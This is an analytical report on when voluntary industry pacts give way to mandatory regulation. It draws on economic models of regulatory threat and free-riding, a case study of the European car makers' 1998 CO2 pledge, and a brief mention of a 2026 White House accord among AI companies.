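# What predicts that a voluntary industry safety pact will be replaced by mandatory regulation

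## What a voluntary pact is, and the ways a law can replace it

A voluntary pact is a public promise by several firms to meet a standard that no law yet requires of them. Governments often welcome such promises because a law takes years to pass and costs money to administer. Firms make them partly in the hope of avoiding a law, and sometimes they succeed. In other cases, a binding law eventually takes over the matter the pact covered, and at that point the pact has been replaced.

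In 1998 the European car makers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. In 2009 the European Union replaced this promise with *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), which set a legal limit of 130 grams for the average new car and charged any manufacturer that exceeded its own target. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. The signed text had no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. The accord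 is too new to have a record, so most of the evidence about what might happen to it comes from older pacts in other industries.

### Three forms

Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD, sorted pacts by how much public authorities are involved. In a unilateral commitment, firms write both the targets and the rules for checking them. The best-known example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1984. In a negotiated agreement, industry and government write the text together, and the government usually agrees not to legislate unless industry misses the target. After German industry pledged in 1995 to curb its greenhouse gases, the federal government announced that it would hold back two ordinances, on waste heat and on energy audits. In a public voluntary scheme, a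 public body sets a standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. Under the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which dates from 1993, firms that have their environmental plans examined by an outside party may advertise that they have done so.

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary pact, but how tightly it binds them afterwards varies a good deal. In the Netherlands, 90 per cent of the negotiated agreements in one 1998 sample were legally binding, because each firm that joined also signed a contract that a civil court could enforce. In Germany, where constitutional law does not allow the government to sign such agreements, the figure was 2 per cent.

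The White House accord does not fit neatly into any of these forms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it, according to accounts Stan relays, and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. That puts it somewhere between an industry pledge and a negotiated agreement, but without the usual bargain, in which the government agrees to hold off on regulating while the companies deliver. Basu describes only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". By contrast, when eight more companies joined an earlier round of American AI pledges in September 2023, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When a law is planned from the start, its passage does not show that the pact failed.

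Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, explained that when a government negotiates instead of legislating, the legislature no longer takes part directly and the trade association carries out the policy. No statute punishes a firm that fails to deliver, so the agreement depends on a regulatory threat, meaning the prospect, as firms see it, that a law will follow if the pact fails.

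### Four troubles

People who write about pacts tend to confuse four problems. Holdouts are firms that matter to a pact's purpose but decline to join it. Free-riding is when firms enjoy a pact's benefits, such as the absence of regulation, without bearing its burdens. Non-compliance is when signatories (firms that have formally joined, themselves or through their trade association) fail to do what they promised. An outgrown pact is one that no longer covers the technology or the level of safety at issue, even if signatories do everything they promised.

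The term "free-riding" causes most of the confusion, because economists apply it to two kinds of firm. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007), free-riders are firms that stay outside an agreement and keep polluting while its members cut back. The paper treats a member's temptation to break its promise as a separate problem, which calls for an enforcer. *Voluntary Approaches*, a late-1990s briefing by the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, gives the example of a trade association member that skips its share of the work but still benefits from the industry's better reputation. The distinction matters for predicting whether a pact will last, because a trade association can expel a member but has no such power over a firm that never joined.

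Not every holdout is a free-rider. A large company may stay out because it dislikes the wording, thinks the text too weak, or already does more than the signatories promise. It is still a holdout because its absence limits what the pact can achieve, but calling it a free-rider assumes a motive. Conversely, a tiny firm that contributes nothing and benefits from the lack of a law is a free-rider but not a holdout, because its signature would hardly matter.

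Non-compliance is possible only if a pact's promises are precise enough to break. Börkey and Lévêque found that the typical industry initiative of the 1990s had qualitative goals and no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had defaulted. A pact can also be outgrown without anyone being at fault. For example, car makers can fully honour an agreement to share the repair data that mechanics read through a socket in the car, while the same data moves to a wireless link with the manufacturer (telematics) that the agreement never mentioned.

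These problems also need different solutions. A law deals directly with holdouts and free-riders outside the pact because it binds them without their consent. Inspections and a penalty within the pact may be enough to address non-compliance. A pact that no longer fits the technology needs a new text, and a statute that specified the old technology would become just as outdated.

### Three routes to a law

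In the most familiar case, firms stay out of the pact or don't do what they promised, and legislators lose patience and replace it with a law. A law can also codify the pact, largely copying what signatories already do, so that it mainly affects firms outside the pact. Legislators may also pass a law even though the signatories kept the pact, because they want more than the firms promised or because something outside the industry has forced them to address the subject.

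Each route has different warning signs. Before a pact fails, observers can see missed targets and missing signatures. Before codification, the pact may look healthier than ever, and the sign to watch is what its signatories are asking legislators for. When a law overtakes a pact that firms are keeping, the signs are elections, accidents and court cases, and the pact itself may show none.

Turning a pact into binding rules can even be part of its design. Börkey and Lévêque describe a Dutch system in the 1990s in which authorities eventually wrote an industry's agreed targets into each plant's operating licence, which local public bodies enforced. In such a system, the move to a binding rule shows that the agreement worked as intended, not that it collapsed.

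It is not always clear whether a law replaced a pact because the pact failed or because lawmakers wanted more than the industry had pledged. *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, attributes the EU's 2009 car regulation to "the failure of an approach based on voluntary agreements". The regulation's preamble gives a different reason: the industry had made progress towards 140 grams, but without further measures the EU would miss its own, stricter goal of 120. The car makers had not promised to meet that goal, so by this account their pledge was too modest. The preamble does not settle the matter, because it is also a diplomatic document, and EU lawmakers had little to gain from insulting an industry they were about to regulate.

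### Why pacts that lasted belong in the comparison

To find out what predicts replacement, we have to compare replaced pacts with pacts that survived, not just look for what the well-known replaced pacts share. Suppose eight out of ten replaced pacts had important holdouts. If eight out of ten surviving pacts also had them, holdouts predict nothing, but if only one did, holdouts are a strong predictor.

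One pact that was replaced without any holdouts is enough to show that replacement can happen without them. But cases that all end in replacement cannot show that holdouts make it more likely, which is the kind of claim a forecast about AI needs. This report therefore includes two pacts that lasted despite criticism, one among American nuclear plant operators and one among companies that make DNA to order. Two cases may be enough to expose a false pattern, if the pacts that lasted share some supposed cause of replacement, but they cannot yield a rate.

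Calculating how often laws replace pacts would require a full list of pacts, and the lists are incomplete even in the best-documented field. An inventory of negotiated environmental agreements in the EU, reproduced by Börkey and Lévêque, lists 312, 11 of them Italian, but a separate study of Italy alone found at least 24. Uncontested pacts leave few records, so published cases are probably skewed towards the dramatic ones.

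A pact can also escape replacement while achieving very little. German industry's climate pledge aimed for a 20 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2005. The collapse and restructuring of East German industry had already produced much of that cut, and according to the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, industry as a whole was 80 per cent of the way to the target when the pledge was announced. Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2012) reviewed evaluations of agreements between business and government, partly to find the conditions for success, in preparation for judging a public health pact in England.

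### Seven questions

Put to replaced and surviving pacts alike, the following questions make the cases comparable.

1. How credible was the threat? McEvoy and Stranlund summarise earlier theoretical work as finding that pacts are most likely to meet their targets when a strong threat of costly regulation stands behind them, and they add that the limited empirical evidence largely agrees. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who hold the same view. Responsible Care offers a rough test, because the same programme ran in countries with different pressures. In Canada, after a run of chemical accidents at home and abroad, the industry feared new legislation, and by 1993 it had outsiders inspecting each plant. The French industry adopted the programme in 1990 with no recent major accident and no law in prospect. Its codes of practice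 were only recommendations, and firms reported on themselves. Two countries differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most. What a strong threat means for replacement is harder to say. It may keep firms honest and so avert the law, or it may be strong precisely because legislators already want one. Threats also fade once a pact is in place, which makes it necessary to ask at the signing and again some years later.

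2. How much of the industry was outside? The answer depends on the unit. The Dutch chemical agreement of 1993 covered 114 of 125 firms. The German climate pledge covered about 70 per cent of industrial energy use, where an energy tax would have reached all of it. For AI companies a count of firms would mean little, since a few of them own most of the computing power.

3. Was the target measurable firm by firm? The car makers' 140 grams applied to the combined fleet of the association's members, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to emission rules, so a laggard could hide behind the average. The law that followed gave each manufacturer its own figure, though manufacturers could still pool their fleets. A measurable target also has to ask for more than would have happened anyway, and there the German pledge fell short: it implied energy efficiency gains of 1.2 per cent a year in an industry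 that had managed 1.8 per cent since 1970.

4. Who checked, and with what sanction? Canadian inspection teams had four members, two from the industry but independent of the plant and two from outside the industry, one of them a local resident. The trade association could expel offenders, though by 1998 it never had. Denmark went much further with its scheme for heavy energy users. Firms that joined paid a reduced carbon tax, and any that broke their commitments owed the full tax, including everything they had saved so far.

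5. Did the technology move out of scope? Here the wording of the pact matters, and so does whether anyone had the job of revising it. A promise about a named device or connector dates faster than a promise about an outcome.

6. Who outside the industry could force a vote? Hansen assumes that a government can block an opposition bill by striking an agreement with industry first. Where that holds, firms need to satisfy only the government. It does not hold everywhere. In some American states voters can put a law on the ballot themselves, and a state legislature can act while Washington stands still. A pact made with one authority gives no protection from the others.

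7. Did signatories themselves want a law? Firms that already bear the cost of a standard may like to see competitors bear it too, and firms that face a dozen different rules may prefer one. The preamble to the 2009 car regulation has a version of this argument: EU-wide targets would give manufacturers more certainty and more flexibility than separate national ones.

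## Why firms sign, and when the pact holds: the economics of a regulatory threat

Economists who model voluntary pacts usually start with a firm whose only reason to sign is a better chance of avoiding a law. Cutting pollution costs the firm money, and its customers don't reward it for doing so. Real firms have other motives too, but leaving them out isolates the effect of the regulatory threat.

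### One firm and one regulator

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who negotiates with one firm, or with a trade association acting for a whole industry, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law, so the firm compares the certain cost of an agreement with the uncertain cost of a law. If the law would cost the firm $20 million and has an even chance of passing, its expected cost is $10 million, and the firm will accept a voluntary target only if it costs no more than that.

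The regulator makes the same comparison and will reject a target so weak that trying to pass a law, which might fail, looks better. This leaves a range of targets both sides would accept, and their bargaining power determines which one they agree on. A regulator who can make one final offer gets nearly the strictest target the industry would accept. If the industry writes the text and the regulator can only accept or reject it, the target may be only slightly better for the regulator than trying to pass the law.

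Segerson and Miceli found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) that, with a single firm, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to gambling on whether a law passes. A more likely law generally produces a more demanding pact. If the law is likely enough, the pact can reach the level of pollution control that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

The same calculation applies after the firm signs. If an election cuts the chance of a law from 50 per cent to 20, the most the firm would now agree to spend falls from $10 million to $4 million, so a $10 million pledge made before the election is no longer worth it to the firm. Where the pact is also a contract, as most Dutch ones were, a court can enforce the pledge, but elsewhere little besides the firm's reputation holds it to its promise.

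### Ten firms and one target

Most pacts cover a whole industry, so each firm can hope that the others will do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether a pact can survive this temptation. In their model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for the whole industry and promises to tax emissions only if the industry exceeds it. The tax would then apply to every firm, including those that did their share. A pact is stable if signatories do at least as well as they would under the tax, none of them would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining. Dawson and Segerson borrowed this test from research on cartels and climate treaties.

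This example uses the same design with invented numbers. Ten equal firms emit 7 units of pollution each, 70 in all, and must jointly cut 40. Cutting *a* units costs a firm *a*²/2 million dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the firms miss the target, the government will tax emissions at $4 million per unit. A taxed firm would cut 4 units, at a cost of $8 million, and pay $12 million in tax on the 3 units it still emits. Regulation would cost each firm $20 million.

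If *k* firms sign, they split the work equally. Each cuts 40/*k* units and pays 800/*k*².

| Signatories | Units each one cuts | Cost to each | Lowest chance of regulation at which signing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 40.0% |
| 9 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 49.4% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 62.5% |
| 7 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 81.6% |
| 6 | 6.7 | 22.2 | none |

Suppose regulation is certain to follow if the firms miss the target. If all ten sign, each pays 8. But any one of them could leave and pay nothing, because the other nine would rather meet the target at 9.9 each than face regulation at 20. For the same reason, a pact of nine loses a member, and so does a pact of eight. At seven, each signatory pays 16.3 and the other three firms pay nothing. If one of the seven left, meeting the target would cost the remaining six 22.2 each, which is more than regulation would. They would give up, the tax would follow,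 and the firm that left would pay 20 instead of 16.3, so it stays. The three outsiders don't join because they would then pay 12.5 instead of nothing.

Dawson and Segerson proved more generally that the only stable pact that meets its target is the smallest one that is still profitable for its members. Such a pact can work indefinitely while other firms free-ride. Its members stay because each knows the pact would collapse if it left.

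The weaker the threat of regulation, the more firms must sign for the pact to hold. If regulation has a 50 per cent chance of following, its expected cost is 10, and nine firms must sign. Below 40 per cent, the expected cost drops under 8, and the pact fails even if all ten sign. If three firms will never sign, the pact holds only if the chance of regulation is at least 82 per cent. This helps to reconcile two apparently contradictory results. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a deal less likely, while Dawson and Segerson, who treat the threat as certain, found that a workable pact always exists.

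Surprisingly, the table also shows fewer signatories when the threat is stronger. Firms facing a strong threat will keep a pact going even if more of their competitors free-ride. When every firm has signed, the threat may be so weak that the pact could collapse if any one of them left.

If the threat of regulation weakens after firms sign, the pact may need more members just when firms have less reason to join. Suppose the seven signed when regulation was certain, and its chance then drops to 50 per cent. Nine signatories could still sustain the pact, but an outsider gains nothing by joining alone, since eight signatories would each pay 12.5 to avoid an expected cost of 10. Two outsiders would have to join at once.

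Some firms can free-ride in this example because the threatened regulation is a tax. If the government instead threatened a rule that each firm cut 4 units, regulation would cost each firm only 8, and a pact would need all ten firms and save them nothing. Dawson and Segerson likewise conclude that an industry has no reason to volunteer when the threatened regulation is perfectly efficient. In this kind of model, firms sign to avoid whatever a law costs them beyond the cut itself, such as tax payments or a prescribed technology. The pact is more expensive for society than the tax would be, because seven firms spend 114 on a cut that all ten could have made for 80.

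### What the ten firms leave out

Real firms differ in size. If one firm emitted 35 of the 70 units and refused to sign, the other nine could not cut 40 units even by closing down, and no threat would save the pact. Small firms do less damage by staying out. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency thought this might have little effect on the environmental results but could still put the agreements at risk.

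Cost doesn't determine who signs, either. In Dawson and Segerson's two-firm example, one firm can make cuts more cheaply, but either could end up making all of them while the other free-rides. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that when a regulator bargains with several firms, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the agreement. So a regulator who insists on every signature may get them by letting the most reluctant firm set the terms.

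The ten firms can also see what each of them does, which is often impossible. When fertiliser washes off many farms into the same river, for example, an inspector can measure the pollution in the river but not each farm's contribution. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, modelled a regulator who gives a group of farmers the chance to meet a water standard voluntarily and, if they miss it, taxes all of them according to the pollution in the water. The threat can lead the farmers to meet the standard in the cheapest way, without the government ever collecting the tax. But if the tax applies only from the failure onwards, the farmers may miss the standard, or some may do the work while others free-ride. Where farms differ, no version of this forward-looking tax both produces the cheapest outcome and rules out free-riding. These bad outcomes disappear if the tax also covers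 the period when the farmers fell short, as it did in Denmark's carbon tax scheme.

Segerson and Wu also had to assume that the threat never lapses. A farmer who expects the threat to end after one good year has no reason to keep up the work the next year.

Among the ten firms, it is also stable for none to sign. A firm that signed alone would have to cut 40 units when it emits only 7, so no firm signs first. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome, because every firm does at least as well under the pact that works. That seems a little optimistic, since the firms would have to coordinate. Segerson and Wu mention that several laboratory trials of a related scheme went poorly. In that scheme, everyone pays a fixed penalty if the group misses its target.

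Laws take years, but Dawson and Segerson assume, for simplicity, that the tax arrives as soon as the pact fails. A firm that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year would treat a law that is certain to arrive in five years like a 62 per cent chance of one today. In the example, the pact would then need nine signatories instead of seven.

### When outsiders compete for the same customers

In the example, a signatory's costs never drive its customers to a rival. Dawson and Segerson defend a similar assumption with evidence that pollution control makes up a small share of production costs even in dirty industries. But a pledge that delays a product or noticeably raises its price could drive customers to a rival.

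Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, modelled an industry with a few firms selling the same good, where a firm with lower costs takes sales from the others. A pact in their model lowers its members' expected costs, perhaps because it makes an expensive law less likely or because members share technology. Some of that benefit spills over to outsiders. If outsiders get all of it, they bear none of the pact's expense and outsell the signatories, so no firm signs. The exception is an industry-wide target like Dawson and Segerson's, where one firm's departure can end the pact.

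If signatories keep part of the benefit for themselves, a large enough pact can give them lower costs than outsiders. Suppose each unit of effort by a signatory lowers every member's costs by 1 and every outsider's by a fraction β, and costs the signatory δ. If *K* members each make one unit of effort, a member's costs fall by *K* − δ and an outsider's by β*K*, so members have lower costs once *K* exceeds δ/(1 − β). If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit and δ is 0.5, the pact needs more than five members before they can undersell outsiders. It needs somewhat more before the extra sales also cover the cost of the pollution control. No firm wants to join until the pact passes that larger size, and then every remaining firm does.

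Brau and Carraro therefore recommend a clause under which a pact takes effect only once a minimum number of firms have signed. By one count they cite, 120 of 122 environmental treaties between governments had some rule of this kind, but they knew of no equivalent in pacts among firms. They also advise regulators to keep membership open, since signatories that profit from their rivals' disadvantage may try to stop them from joining.

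### The price of a political fight

Somebody has to bring the law about. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, gave that job to a group of campaigners. The industry moves first and chooses a level of voluntary effort, *V*. The campaigners then decide whether to spend *k* on a political fight for a law that would demand a higher level, *M*, and that would pass with probability ρ. A fight gains them *M* − *V* if they win, so they stay at home as long as ρ(*M* − *V*) is no more than *k*. An industry that wants peace does just enough to reach that point:

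*V* = *M* − *k*/ρ

The industry gains nothing by making more effort than it needs to keep campaigners from fighting for a law. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, the law would demand a level of protection, *M*, of 0.5 and has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If a fight costs the campaigners 0.17, an industry effort of about 0.31 is enough to prevent it. If that cost falls to 0.05, the industry needs an effort of about 0.44. The industry chooses its effort only once in this model, but the formula implies that a pact still at 0.31 would no longer prevent a fight, even if every signatory had done exactly what it promised. An accident that makes headlines could lower the cost of a fight, as could a rule that lets voters put a law on the ballot or an organisation left over from an earlier campaign. A rise in *M* increases the effort needed by the same amount.

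Lyon and Maxwell disagree with Segerson and Miceli about the effect of a stronger threat. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the industry volunteers enough to prevent a campaign for a law only if that costs less than facing the campaign and risking the law. An effort of *z* costs *z*². Suppose a campaign costs the campaigners 0.05. If the law has less than a 10 per cent chance of passing, they don't campaign whatever the industry does. Between 10 and about 17 per cent, a modest effort by the industry is enough to deter them. From about 17 to 75 per cent, deterring them costs too much, and the industry does nothing. Above that, it volunteers almost as much as the law would require. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue that becomes more pressing over the years might see an early round of pledges, then a quiet period, then a second round. The quiet period shrinks as campaigns become more expensive,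 and disappears above a cost of about 0.07.

Firms seldom know what a political fight would cost their opponents. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, this uncertainty increased an industry's voluntary effort when fights were typically expensive, because firms guarded against the occasional group that could afford one, and reduced it when fights were typically cheap.

### Legislatures open to lobbying

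The models so far treat the chance of a law as fixed, but lobbying can change it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), that chance depends on a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby to influence a legislature considering a pollution quota. In this model, a pact that leaves society better off always emerges, and it is more efficient than the quota. This is encouraging for regulators who distrust their legislature, but it also means that the industry can spend money on weakening the threat instead of meeting the target. Since most pacts are not legally enforceable, firms can promise enough to head off a law, keep lobbying until the law looks unlikely, and then do less than they promised.

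A harsher law can be a weaker threat because it may be less likely to pass. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, assume that a pollution tax becomes less likely to pass as the industry's losses from it grow. In the ten-firm example, a law that costs each firm 20 and has a 90 per cent chance of passing (an expected cost of 18) would do more to hold a pact together than a law that costs 40 and has a 40 per cent chance (an expected cost of 16).

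The same paper describes a case that fits the threat models badly. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Lobbyists had begun organising against it before Clinton took office, Congress filled it with exemptions, and by June the White House had given up. That October the administration published a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that they typically used such programmes where they had no legal power to require anything. Johnson & Johnson joined several and got lighting seminars, free software and a database of electric motors. Because the threat of a tax had already failed, firms had little to avert by joining, and the programmes' commitments were mild. The United States missed the plan's goal of returning its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990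 levels by 2000. A weak pact like this may last a long time because nobody has the votes to replace it.

### Predictions that case histories can test

On this theory, a pact should survive holdouts as long as its signatories can still reach the target for less than the expected cost of a law. In the example, a pact with three permanent holdouts survives when the chance of regulation is 90 per cent but collapses when it is 70 per cent. If a pact collapsed while the threat was strong and its signatories could reach the target, that would count against Dawson and Segerson's theory.

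The pact should also collapse abruptly. A signatory that stays only because leaving would make the pact fail has no reason to stay once another firm has caused it to fail. If signatories keep meeting their commitments for years after the pact has clearly missed its target, something other than the threat of regulation is motivating them, perhaps customers, insurers or a trade association that can punish them.

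Compliance with a pact should fall when an election or a court ruling makes a law less likely. The two accounts differ on what happens as a law becomes more likely. Segerson and Miceli would expect firms to promise steadily more, while Lyon and Maxwell allow for a middle range of likelihood in which the industry stops volunteering and fights the law. Case histories are a better place to look for that range than statistical studies of real programmes, which rarely have a good measure of how likely firms thought a law was.

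A law passed because campaigning became cheaper should also differ in content from one passed after signatories default on the pact. The first would probably require more than the pact did, since the signatories were already delivering that much. After a default, legislators have less need to set a new target, because enforcing the old one would be an improvement.

None of these models includes a signatory that wants a law, but the ten-firm example suggests why one might. Seven firms pay 16.3 each while three pay nothing. A law requiring all ten to cut 4 units would cost each of the seven only 8, about half what the pact costs them. They would have reason to ask for it once they trusted the legislature to pass that law and not the tax. Signatories should therefore start lobbying for regulation when the pact is expensive to keep, several competitors have stayed out, and the proposed law closely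 resembles the pact.

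## The European car makers' CO2 pledge, 1998 to 2009

The car makers' pledge is a useful first case because its target was a number that could be checked against new data each year. Almost every major car maker joined, but the pledge failed, mostly because the companies never agreed which of them would make the CO2 cuts.

### How a 9.5 per cent offer became a 25 per cent promise

In March 1991 Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, announced that average fuel consumption would fall to 5 litres per 100 kilometres by 2005, or about 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km). The EU's environment ministers later adopted 120 g/km as their own goal. In December 1995 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy for reaching it through fuel economy labels in showrooms, monitoring of new cars, car taxes that reflected CO2, and a voluntary agreement with the industry. National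 governments had rejected a CO2 element in road tax in 1992, and a new proposal in 1995 also failed, so the strategy had to rely mainly on the agreement.

Until recently, scholars knew the negotiations mainly from interviews and published reports. For *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) used the internal files of PSA, the French group that made Peugeots and Citroëns, which also held papers from the European car makers' association, ACEA. She found that the industry did not want the deal. In 1996 ACEA's president asked the Commission whether it would be better to stick to the national pledges that German and French makers were already giving. In 1997 ACEA offered an average of 155 g by 2005, a cut of 9.5 per cent from 1995. It had measured that figure with a test that was being replaced, and the equivalent on the new test was about 169 g.

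The Commission dismissed the offer as "business as usual". That October the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, warned in a public letter that if the talks failed, legislators would divide the target among the makers. The European Parliament had called for binding limits, and PSA's Brussels office believed Parliament wanted 90 g. On 18 February 1998, at a workshop in Strasbourg, the Commission showed the makers what a law might contain, including trade bans and financial penalties for models with high fuel consumption. It also told them 140 g on the new test was the weakest target it would accept. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 g, a cut of 25 per cent.

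Engines had changed little in those few months, but the threat of regulation had grown, and the car makers' promise grew with it, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. The files come from one car maker and its lobby, who had little reason to portray themselves as in control, but IEEP's account also describes ACEA giving way to pressure from the Commission and national governments.

The Commission made the deal, but Parliament was the body that most wanted a law. The Commission's industry department had told ACEA as early as 1996 that it might reconsider the 120 g goal, and it used Parliament's 90 g goal to frighten the car makers into an agreement that kept Parliament out. A Renault executive wrote that Parliament's involvement "makes it uncontrollable". The pact therefore satisfied the Commission but left Parliament wanting more.

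### What the makers promised

In a text dated 29 July 1998, ACEA promised that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit 140 g/km of CO2 by 2008, down from 186 g/km in 1995. The average was to reach 165 to 170 g/km by 2003, and some members would sell models emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000. In 2003, ACEA would review whether the whole fleet could reach 120 g/km by 2012. ACEA made this promise on the assumption that it would fully substitute for new CO2 laws or taxes for as long as ACEA kept it.

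ACEA also wanted its rivals to make a similar promise. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, preferred a 25 per cent cut, which would have left them above 140 g because they started from about 196 g. The Commission insisted on 140 g and threatened them with a directive, as it had ACEA. Both agreed in 1999, with an extra year to meet the target. According to DieselNet, the 22 companies in the three associations sold about 90 per cent of the EU's new cars.

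EU treaties gave the Commission no power to sign contracts with private bodies, so it recognised the pledges in non-binding recommendations. Denmark wanted a law drafted at once, ready to use if ACEA fell short, but the other governments rejected this as a sign of bad faith. Parliament later asked for a legal framework around the pledges, but the Commission refused because agreeing might suggest that it distrusted the manufacturers.

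Monitoring was stricter on paper. Under a 2000 decision, national authorities recorded the maker, weight, engine power and CO2 emissions of every new car and sent the data to Brussels. The Commission and the associations then judged each association's overall progress. Publication was slow, and *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment, criticised a delay that would hold back the 2004 figures until late summer 2006, two years before the deadline.

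### Where the makers lost the pace

The table gives each association's average in g/km, as DieselNet reports it. The last two columns are calculated from ACEA's figures. ACEA's members needed to cut emissions by about 2.2 per cent a year to go from 186 g/km to 140 g/km in 13 years.

| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | ACEA's cut that year | Yearly cut ACEA then needed to reach 140 g by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
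| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 1.9% (yearly average since 1995) | 2.3% |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
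| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 3.0% | missed |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | 4.7% | |

ACEA's members nearly kept pace until 2000 and then fell behind every year until 2008. Hardly anyone had to admit it, because the interim target for 2003 was so loose. A steady fall from 186 g to 140 g would have reached about 158 g that year, but the target was 165 to 170 g, so ACEA's 162.5 g counted as early success. JAMA and KAMA met their interim targets too. The 2003 review was a chance to tighten the pledge, but it produced no promise to reach 120 g.

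By 2005 ACEA needed to cut emissions by more than 4 per cent a year to meet its target. An unnamed Commission official told the trade news site Just Auto that the makers would average 145 to 148 g in 2008, and that it was "politically incorrect to say it". That forecast proved too low. When the average was about 160 g, ACEA's secretary general, Ivan Hodac, still saw "absolutely no reason to conclude today that we will not reach the target", according to T&E's *New figures show car manufacturers failing on CO2*.

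None of the three associations reached the 140 g/km target. ACEA achieved about 34 g/km of the 46 g/km cut it had promised. JAMA and KAMA, which had been reluctant, came within 3 g/km of the target in 2009, though the recession helped that year.

### A target that belonged to nobody

ACEA's members made very different cars. The second column below gives their average CO2 emissions, from figures compiled in 1998 that Milor found in PSA's files. ACEA had stated its pledge both as 140 g and as a 25 per cent cut, and the other two columns apply each reading.

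| Maker | Average, g/km | Cut needed to reach 140 g | Level after a 25% cut, g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 17% | 127 |
| PSA | 173 | 19% | 130 |
| Volkswagen | 182 | 23% | 137 |
| BMW | 201 | 30% | 151 |
| Daimler-Benz | 227 | 38% | 170 |

Makers of small cars would naturally take 140 g as their own target, and makers of large cars would take a 25 per cent cut. If every company had met the target that suited it, the average would still have ended above 140 g. Some companies had to cut emissions further, but the pledge did not specify which ones.

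Milor concludes that the makers did not secretly divide up the target in the final pledge, as many people suspected. They had done so for the failed 155 g offer, with 150 g for makers of ordinary cars and a 15 per cent cut for Porsche, Daimler-Benz, Volvo and BMW. This time, the makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 g to make up for the German luxury brands and Volvo, the Commission's competition department considered a split illegal, and arguing about it might have prevented a deal before the deadline. In 1999 a PSA executive even objected to an ACEA document listing each company's progress, because it would open "the Pandora box of burden sharing".

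This made the usual temptation to free-ride much stronger. Unlike the signatories in Dawson and Segerson's model, a car maker in 2002 had no reason to think that the pact's survival depended on its own effort. No company had an individual share of the target to meet, so strictly speaking none ever broke its word. Just Auto reported that when critics singled out particular makers, ACEA replied that the target was an industry average and should be judged as one. Investors were also poorly informed. *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, criticised companies for not disclosing their commitments or, with the exception of BMW, their strategies for meeting them.

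The car makers also had little to lose by missing the 140 g target. Unlike the Danish firms that broke their carbon tax commitments, they never had to pay anything. They still feared a law. A 1999 PSA note warned that the legal texts were ready and would be adopted very quickly if ACEA acted in bad faith. But a law would have come years later and applied to every company, including any that had done more than its share.

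Meanwhile new cars grew heavier and more powerful, which offset part of the gain from better engines. A maker that sold bigger cars kept the profit, but their higher emissions counted against the whole association's average. The switch to diesel helped lower the average, since diesel cars emitted less CO2 (154 g against 171 g for petrol in ACEA's 2003 fleet). DieselNet counts the pledges as an important cause of the switch, so some of the progress came from a change of fuel, which also produced more soot.

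### The industry's defence

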